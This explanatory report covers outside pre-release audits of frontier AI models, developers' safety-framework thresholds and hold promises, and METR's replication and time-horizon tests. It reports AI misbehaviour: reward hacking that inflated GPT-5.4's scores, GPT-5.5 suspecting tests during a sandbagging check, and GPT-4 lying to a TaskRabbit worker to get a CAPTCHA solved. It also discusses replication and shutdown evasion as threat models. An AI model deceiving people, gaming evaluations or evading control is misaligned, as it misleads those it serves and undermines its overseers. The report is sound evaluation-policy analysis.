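# Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI Models Before Release, and Promises to Withhold Models That Fail

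## What a pre-deployment audit is and what its result can show

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Their developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models for dangerous abilities before release, and since GPT-4 in 2023 some have let outsiders test them too. In a pre-deployment audit, an outside party examines a model, its safeguards or the developer's safety claims before the model's release. If the audit finds a serious enough problem, the developer may impose a hold, which means delaying the release, restricting it to selected customers or canceling it. Some developers have promised holds in published policies called safety frameworks.

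*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "audit" for rigorous outside checks of a developer's claims, systems and practices by people with "deep, secure access to non-public information". It notes that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. METR, a nonprofit that tested early versions of GPT-4 and of Anthropic's Claude, rejected the label for its own work in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. It described those tests as informal pilots or research collaborations, all under a nondisclosure agreement, and said they gave nobody meaningful oversight. Because the broad sense of "audit" includes such pilots, the word alone doesn't show how thorough an examination was.

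### Capabilities, safeguards and practices

An outsider can examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or how its developer manages risk. A good result on one is weak evidence about the other two.

Capability tests check whether the model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon, break into a computer network, or work for long stretches beyond human control. The simplest are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks scored the same way for every model. In red-teaming, people (often specialists in the field) probe the model as an attacker would. In agent evaluations, the model gets tools and a job with many steps, such as finding a string of text hidden in a target computer system. Uplift studies are the most direct method and the slowest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives an example from biology in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment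 Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. One group of people gets the model, a control group gets only web search, and both attempt steps of the same laboratory protocol. The difference between the groups is the uplift, the danger the model adds to what people could already do.

Safeguards are the measures that limit misuse: training the model to refuse, filters that block requests, and restrictions on who gets access. Evaluators have to test a model without safeguards to measure its capability, and with them to measure how well they prevent misuse. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on an OpenAI model of June 2026, shows how much the two results can differ. One task asked for genetic sequences that would slip past the screening software of companies that make DNA to order. The version with safeguards refused outright. A helpful-only version, without refusal training, set a new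 high score on the task, using a known method that a criminal would find inconvenient in practice. An evaluator with access only to the version with safeguards would have learned that it refused, but not how well the model could do the task.

The third subject is the developer itself: how it protects its models from theft, how it uses them internally before release, and who makes the safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues argue that tests of a model in isolation miss these factors, and that a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer. Outsiders can also check the developer's reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes reviewers who trace the argument from test results to a claim such as "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development", looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. These reviewers need documents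 more than access to the model. They cannot catch a fault in how the developer ran the tests unless someone runs the tests again.

### The main evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), called ARC Evals until December 2023, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive, or in the words of ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, "covertly work against their developers' intentions". SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests models for knowledge and skills relevant to biological weapons. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests models' ability to attack computer systems. Transluce, a research nonprofit, examines models' behaviour and the quality of developers' own evaluations.

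Two government bodies do similar work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests for chemical, biological and cyber misuse, among other risks. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. According to Brundage and colleagues, both have found safety problems before release, and developers then fixed them.

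All the private evaluators depend on the goodwill of the companies they test. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR has disclosed that this free access and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, discloses when it does, and refuses any payment that depends on the results.

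### The course of an audit

An audit begins when the developer supplies a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some point in its training. Training may continue afterwards, so the checkpoint is not always the model the public gets. SecureBio had several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and reported results for the one that OpenAI identified as representative of the launch version, and for a helpful-only copy of it. An outsider depends on the developer's word for that identification. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* also asks for the ability to turn safeguards on and off, a way to train the model further on chosen tasks, and technical discussions with the staff who know the model best.

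Evaluators next try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They rewrite prompts, fine-tune the model, and build software around it that supplies tools and handles errors. They tune this setup on one set of tasks and score it on another, since using the same tasks for both would overstate the result. AISI also writes down its methods and the form of its results in advance, partly because it has so little time once the model arrives.

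The time an audit needs depends on its depth. AISI's lightest round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including the report, and its deepest, with full expert red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study, takes several weeks. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, which is too short for AISI's deepest round.

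Evaluators next compare the results with a threshold, the level of a capability at which the safety framework requires stronger safeguards or a hold. This comparison requires an argument about how much danger a score implies. GPT-5.6 Sol scored above every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks, but so had earlier OpenAI models, and being able to answer hard questions is not the same as being able to produce a weapon. AISI's stated goal is to attach a set of tests to each threshold and to fix in advance which results would count as crossing it. It was still working towards that when it wrote *Early lessons*.

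The developer sees the auditor's draft report and comments on it. Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. SecureBio lets developers mark confidential business information for removal but does not let them remove unfavourable findings. Anthropic's agreement with METR similarly lets the company require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

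The developer alone usually decides whether to release a model. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of tests, fixes and further tests before that decision. This testing is not always finished before a model is first released. SecureBio tested the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol only after OpenAI had opened the model to a limited set of organisations, so the result could not have informed that limited release. The model refused 66% of the high-risk biology prompts, while the best performers refuse more than 90%.

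The last step is publication. The developer usually issues a system card, its own report on the model's tests and safeguards, and mentions the outside results there, often with little detail on how the evaluators reached them. Some evaluators publish their own full reports. SecureBio does so to keep its findings from being taken out of context.

### Why a capability test sets a lower bound

A capability test can establish a minimum for what a model can do, but not a maximum. If evaluators ask a model to break into a practice network and it genuinely succeeds, they know it can do the task. If it fails, the failure alone doesn't show whether the model lacks the ability or the evaluators didn't find the right prompt or tools, or didn't try for long enough.

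The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy describes tests of maximal capability as helping to establish a model's "upper bound". Evaluators aim for that bound but do not obtain it. AISI concedes that it has "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out as much capability as a well-motivated actor could.

Weak elicitation can hide much of what a model can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites AISI's tests on simulated networks, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget. A score at 10 million tokens would have been accurate for that budget but badly misleading as a ceiling. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own simulated networks when the software around the model condensed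 earlier work to keep the relevant parts in view.

Chance adds a separate problem, and this one has an exact size. Let *p* be the true probability that the model succeeds on one attempt, and suppose that the attempts are independent. The probability of *n* failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no success at all, set this probability equal to 5% and solve:

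*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 10 attempts the answer is about 26%. That is the 95% one-sided upper bound: a model that succeeds about one time in four would still fail ten times running in 5% of such tests. With 100 attempts the bound falls to about 3%, and it takes roughly 300 to bring it down to 1%. (For large *n*, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.)

An attacker who can try 100 times against a true success rate of 3% has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. How much this matters depends on what each attempt costs and whether failures expose the attacker, which is why OpenAI recommends that reports consider the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. At 3%, an attacker needs about 33 attempts on average, so the low rate offers little protection if each attempt costs a few dollars of computing.

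The calculation accounts only for chance and assumes the same model, task and setup throughout. More attempts cannot make up for poor elicitation. If a tool is missing, a hundred attempts give a tight bound only on what the model does without that tool.

Test results show the least a model can do only if its recorded successes are genuine, and some are not. In reward hacking, a model gets credit through a shortcut in the task or the scoring. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after human reviewers disallowed the successes that came from reward hacking. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated rate, usually 50%. Contamination, where the answers were in the training data or the model could look them up, also inflates scores.

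A model might also fail on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. To test GPT-5.5 for this, Apollo Research led it to understand that high scores might block its deployment or cause its developer to remove the capability. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with 0% in the comparison runs. The correct answers are reassuring, but this suspicion makes it harder to say how the model would act if it thought nobody was checking.

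Safeguard tests are lopsided in the same way. One working jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent, proves that the safeguards can be bypassed, while a week without one shows only that these testers, using these methods, found none in that time. An audit can therefore give firmer grounds for withholding a model than for releasing it. AISI similarly says that the science is too young for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe. Negative results are still some evidence, especially when capable people have tried hard and in different ways. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. He also said that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the settings of the test. Results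 can also become outdated, because a new tool, further training or a better jailbreak can change what users get from the same model after its release.

### Four questions for any audit

How much an audit's result is worth, and what it could have changed, depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Who tested? Evaluators differ in expertise and in what they owe the developer, which usually chooses them.
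2. With what access? A week with the public version and a month with a helpful-only copy can produce opposite findings about the same model.
3. What counted as failure? If nobody fixed the failing result beforehand, almost any score can pass.
4. Who decided on release? An evaluator may advise against a launch and have no power to stop it.

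## What developers have promised, and which capabilities trigger a hold

Developers have already said, at least on paper, what counts as failure and who decides. Their broadest promise dates from 21 May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted online. Each company agreed to name thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The text, published by the UK government as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits them "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can bring its risks below the thresholds.

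Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere, Mistral AI, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Naver, Samsung and Zhipu.ai among the signatories. The other three of the original 16 signatories were Meta, xAI and Inflection AI, and four more companies had joined by February 2025.

Each company sets its own thresholds. Under the commitments, companies should seek "input from trusted actors", including home governments where appropriate, but none of these actors is given the final decision. One signatory could therefore release a model that another would withhold, and both would have kept the same promise. Companies should also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks.

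Many signatories published frameworks, but not all of these include conditions for halting development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 of them and finds such conditions in eight. The policies of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had none at the time of the comparison, although all four companies had signed the Seoul pledge.

### How a threshold leads to a hold

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit sequence of steps. It concerns "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical.

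OpenAI staff first test a model and report on its capabilities. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, then advises whether the model has reached a threshold. If it has, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group advises whether these "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee, accepts or rejects the advice. A High rating for biology or cyber requires adequate safeguards before release. A Critical rating also requires them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

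A developer can still release a model that reaches a threshold once its safeguards are strong enough. In September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*) and released it that month with stronger safeguards.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers models from the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, names "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose severe risk without extra protections. Under version 3.0, a model at one of these levels could go on general release only after an internal body had approved a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research.

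Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead.

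The table lists the main thresholds. The Google rows follow the wording of version 3.0, from September 2025. Version 3.1, from April 2026, merged the AI research and misalignment categories and added "tracked" capability levels in some fields.

| Capability | Developer | Threshold | What must follow | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons with potential for catastrophic damage | Filters, access controls, red-teaming and security at least as strong as its existing "ASL-3" protections | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
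| | Anthropic | Can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons | The same protections over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers | As above |
| | OpenAI | High: enables novices to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole process without human help | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | OpenAI's leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice |
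| | Google | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Approved safety case before general release, and stronger security | Internal governance bodies |
| Cyberattack | Anthropic | None | No set response | Not applicable |
| | OpenAI | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: develops working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and executes novel attacks from a broad goal | As for biology | As above |
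| | Google | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | As for biology | As above |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic | Can replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Security research, full logging of critical development work, and alignment tests; a delay in the two situations described below | As above |
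| | OpenAI | High: like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated AI research | High: stronger security. Critical: as for biology | As above |
| | Google | Substantially accelerates AI progress, or can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI | Safety case, including for large internal deployments, and stronger security | As above |
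| Autonomous replication | Anthropic | None since October 2024 | No set response | Not applicable |
| | OpenAI | None; a "research category" | Further study | Not applicable |
| | Google | None since February 2025 | No set response | Not applicable |

The same test result could therefore require one company to act but not another. A model that automates attacks on hardened networks crosses one of OpenAI's thresholds but none of Anthropic's. Anthropic may still withhold such a model, since its policy allows it to pause for reasons not listed there, but it has not promised to do so.

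Companies also remove capabilities from their lists. OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025, arguing that the risk does not fit the definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive" because the Critical level in the framework's first version had described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Google, by contrast, added a critical level for harmful manipulation a few months later.

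### The difficulty of defining automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research leaves a lot to judgment. One way to reach it requires AI to progress at double the usual rate, and Anthropic must also find it plausible that AI's own research contributions account for much of the change. If computing power normally triples in a year and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as useful, the usual yearly gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

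Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026. Under version 3.4, the threshold is not met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown elsewhere and keep progress steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without them. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend gives no strong reason to expect this. The drawback is that AI could be doing most of the research before the company had to declare the threshold reached.

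No single test can settle whether a model has crossed such a threshold. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, specified its evaluations in advance. The 2024 version replaced them with a written case that the model is still far enough from the threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or flag danger too early. This change makes the policy more adaptable but makes it harder for an outsider to show that a model has failed. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessments than it would like.

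### Autonomous replication as a former trigger

Autonomous replication is a model's ability to obtain computing resources, copy itself to them and keep running without human help. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all once treated it as a formal trigger. Anthropic's first policy called for stronger safeguards if a model had this ability. OpenAI's first framework, of December 2023, rated a model Critical if it could survive and replicate in the wild with minimal instruction. Google's first framework, of May 2024, set a critical level for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware.

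Anthropic turned its replication threshold into a "checkpoint" in October 2024, so a model that reached it would get more tests but not automatically more safeguards. The company said it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and no longer thought replication at that level called for ASL-3 protections. The nearest entry in Anthropic's current policy concerns misaligned systems with access to sensitive assets and some capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Google removed its replication level in February 2025. Two months later, OpenAI moved replication to its research categories, which cover capabilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for tracking.

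A reasonable argument for the change is that the harm a self-copying model can do depends on its other abilities. But if an outside evaluator now showed that a model could copy itself, that result by itself would not oblige any of the three developers to withhold it. OpenAI does list loss of control as a risk in its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. OpenAI (2026) wrote that document to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation.

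### What outsiders may do

None of the three policies gives an outside evaluator a veto. OpenAI commits to bringing in third parties to test capabilities or safeguards if it judges that a release warrants this and suitable testers are available. Its Safety Advisory Group may also ask independent experts for an opinion, which it weighs with the other evidence. Google DeepMind makes a looser commitment on its *Frontier Safety* page, where it promises to involve external parties "where required or appropriate". The newsletter Frontier Risk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the new governance section thin and concluded that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

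Anthropic gives a more detailed role to outsiders, who review the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. An external reviewer sees a nearly unredacted private version, then publishes its view of the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and the company says they should not depend entirely on AI developers for their revenue. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. These terms make reviewers less dependent on the developer's goodwill than most private evaluators.

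The policy requires such a review in only two situations. One is when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the report's public version omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of Anthropic's board and must approve the choice of reviewers, requests one.

The timing also limits what a reviewer can change. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, normally after the two executives have approved it, and have 30 days to comment. Not every release comes with a Risk Report. When Anthropic publicly releases a significantly more capable model, it must publish its own risk analysis, but no outsider has to check that analysis first. A critical review could embarrass the company and influence its next decision, but the model it covers might already be on sale. Anthropic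 calls the arrangement an experiment and says it will try to have the outside review done before the board's.

### Exceptions for competition

OpenAI may lower its own requirements for a High or Critical capability if a rival releases a model with that capability and no comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists four conditions for doing so. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Two months earlier, Google had added a broader reservation to version 2.0 of its framework, saying that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

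The reasoning behind such clauses is that a safeguard matters only for the harm it prevents. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from one unprotected model, safeguarding a second model of equal ability may prevent little harm. This argument is plausible for misuse, where one model can substitute for another, but much weaker for loss of control, because each misaligned model is a separate danger. If two models each had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, running both would raise the chance to almost 2%, regardless of which company released its model first.

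OpenAI alone judges whether the conditions hold. If the rival has no safeguards, even weak ones would be "more protective", so most of the restraint must come from the condition on overall risk. In its 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch considered the new version clearly better organised than the old. But it found the framework "not much of a commitment" in substance, even without the exception, because it generally doesn't state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

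Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped a general commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards and tied any promised delay to what competitors do. Under version 2.2, of May 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place, though it could use interim measures while it finished those safeguards.

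Anthropic's promise to delay now applies only to models past the automated-research threshold, and only in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. It promises no delay in the remaining case, a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, where commercial pressure to release would be greatest.

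Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". As a check on the argument, it requires both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report if the decision to proceed depends heavily on the risks that other companies create anyway.

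Supporters of the new version say the old promise was never as firm as it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not match them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice. It also warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

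Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, says one of his main criticisms of Anthropic is that it no longer has unilateral commitments to slow or stop. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who listed sacrifices the company had made for safety, including strict biology filters and delaying a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that these were sacrifices but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

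Amodei's examples are evidence that Anthropic sometimes holds back, but they do not replace the promise, which was meant to tell outsiders what the company would do when holding back was hardest. Anthropic could revise the old policy, but it had to do so in public and face the criticism. The new policy lets it go ahead in a close race without breaking its word. This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, which makes no exception for competition, unless a company defines intolerable risk relative to what its rivals are already doing.

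### Revisions in the second half of 2026

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rework the Preparedness Framework, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The reason, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, is that more capable models carry greater risks while the company is still developing and testing them. The added monitoring requires about 20% extra computing, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In September OpenAI proposed a checkpoint during training, before release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful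 behaviour. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify this, but its list of safety posts from 7 October to 9 November includes no new version of the Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic is also reconsidering its policy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company's October roadmap calls for a policy framework on the speed of AI research, because rules against releasing dangerous models may not be enough. The company then warned in a filing for its stock market listing that it might soon reach its automated-research threshold, though no current model had been found to exceed it. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic also admitted that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration immediately, and it was considering changes to the policy to keep humans in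 control of development.

If a model crossed that threshold, the promises that depend on competitors would apply. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news item, relayed a Financial Times report in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. This secondhand report is not enough to establish that a model had crossed the threshold.

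On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. It also delayed early training of its next model by six weeks and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained models for research on their successors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei described the six-week delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular safety risk. Version 3.1 of the policy had explicitly stated that the company may pause even when the policy does not require it. Amodei announced the steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still called a general halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

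On the same day, OpenAI proposed its own industry-wide limits, which developers could pass only after showing adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to reliably monitor a model's behaviour (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason for common standards. Investors seem to have been less concerned about Anthropic's pause, since *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares jumped on the news. However, a single day's trading is weak evidence of the cost of a hold, and Amodei himself called the delays costly.

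## Outside tests for autonomous replication, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

METR has tested OpenAI's models since before the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, when it was still ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). METR lists nine evaluations of OpenAI models between that test and June 2026. It first tested whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. Later it measured something more general, the length of the tasks a model can complete alone, and based its arguments about replication risk on that.

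### ARC Evals and GPT-4

OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts to examine GPT-4, including a team from ARC. According to the system card in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the team put the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate jobs to copies of itself. They wanted to know whether this program, running on a cloud server with a little money and an account with a language model provider, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust.

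The team tested parts of that job separately. The tasks included phishing a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, making sensible high-level plans, hiding traces on the current server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

In the TaskRabbit test, GPT-4 asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. When prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that, according to ARC's fuller account, people set up much of what the model did. The test is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could lie convincingly, but weak evidence that it could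 have planned and carried out the scheme alone.

ARC's preliminary finding was that the several early versions of GPT-4 it tested were ineffective at autonomous replication. ARC could not fine-tune these versions and never had the final model, which could take in more text at once and in some cases solved problems better. Both improvements were relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. The system card states that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the released model, but OpenAI released GPT-4 before ARC had done either.

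Kinniment, Sato and colleagues later published a fuller set of tests in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). They counted a system as capable of replication if it could make money, use it to buy computing power, install itself on new machines, and try another approach when one failed. They did not require it to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because they wanted the threshold to cover a model that somebody else had already stolen or leaked.

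The researchers ran four agents, three built on GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, once each on 12 tasks. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a complete phishing attack, and all were meant to be easier than replicating in the real world. Nine of the 48 runs succeeded. In the phishing task, one agent researched a different person with the same name as the target, wrote an unconvincing copy of a Harvard login page and got stuck in a loop while signing up for web hosting. Staff overrode the model's refusals, which made up about 6% of its actions in that run, because they were testing its ability rather than its willingness.

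The released GPT-4 completed four of the tasks, while a pre-release version running with nearly the same software completed one. This suggests that the public got a model somewhat better at these tasks than the early version, as the system card had warned might happen. The evidence is weak because each agent had one attempt per task and the team had developed its web browsing tool partly on one of those four tasks.

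Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from capable of replication, and that casual users were very unlikely to come close without fine-tuning. They claimed no upper bound on the models' abilities and offered little assurance about the next generation. OpenAI's tests of the later GPT-4o had the same weakness. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a score of 0% on replication tasks across 100 trials, though the model completed some of the steps. Evaluators can't tell from a score of zero how close a model is to succeeding, or how fast it is getting closer. Kinniment and colleagues had suggested looking for tasks on which performance improves continuously, so that evaluators could forecast it.

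### Measuring autonomy by the length of tasks

METR's time horizon is a measure of this kind. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between one second and 30 hours. Professionals with about five years of relevant experience attempted most of the tasks, and METR used the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as each task's length. The researchers estimated the length of a minority of tasks themselves. Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times.

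METR next fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near zero, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length. If *t* is the length of the task, the formula is equivalent to:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

The fitting procedure estimates *h* and *β* for each agent. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The value of *β* sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

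The horizon at 80% is so much shorter because an 80% success rate requires odds of 4 to 1, while a 50% rate requires only even odds. Under the formula, the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^*β*. If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and *β* is 1, its odds on a one-hour task are 2 to 1, which is a 67% chance of success. It reaches 80% only on tasks of 30 minutes or less, and 95%, which requires odds of 19 to 1, only on tasks of about six minutes or less.

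METR's fitted curves are often a little flatter than this, and Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. They did not have enough data to measure 95% horizons reliably. Reliability matters for replication because a rogue agent that fails half the time, or even a tenth of the time, may be caught on one of its failures. An agent with an 80% chance of succeeding at each of five separate steps gets through all five only about a third of the time.

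From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, and the 80% horizon grew at nearly the same rate. METR is more confident in this trend than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's estimate in the same direction.

The "human time" for a task depends heavily on who is timed. On a small set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. Agents also did worse on messier tasks, where feedback was unclear or they had to seek out information. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that some tasks are quick for people but hard for AI, and others the reverse, so task length alone cannot explain all progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) criticises METR's chart and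 uses different statistical models to refit its data, which by then covered 228 tasks.

A time horizon describes performance on software tasks in a test environment. Using it to judge whether a model could survive on its own in the world requires a further argument.

### GPT-5 and the argument from tasks to risk

METR made that argument in its review of GPT-5. It received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results about three weeks later, on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August. These dates come from the blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which an AI model compiled and miclchen spot-checked. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that OpenAI had given outside evaluators much more access than usual, which made the evaluation more meaningful (Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*).

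The review considered three threats, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. The first was automated AI research, which METR defines as AI speeding up researchers more than tenfold or otherwise causing a rapid jump in capability. The second was rogue replication, in which a system acquires and keeps the resources it needs to operate independently and evades shutdown. The third was sabotage of the developer's own work.

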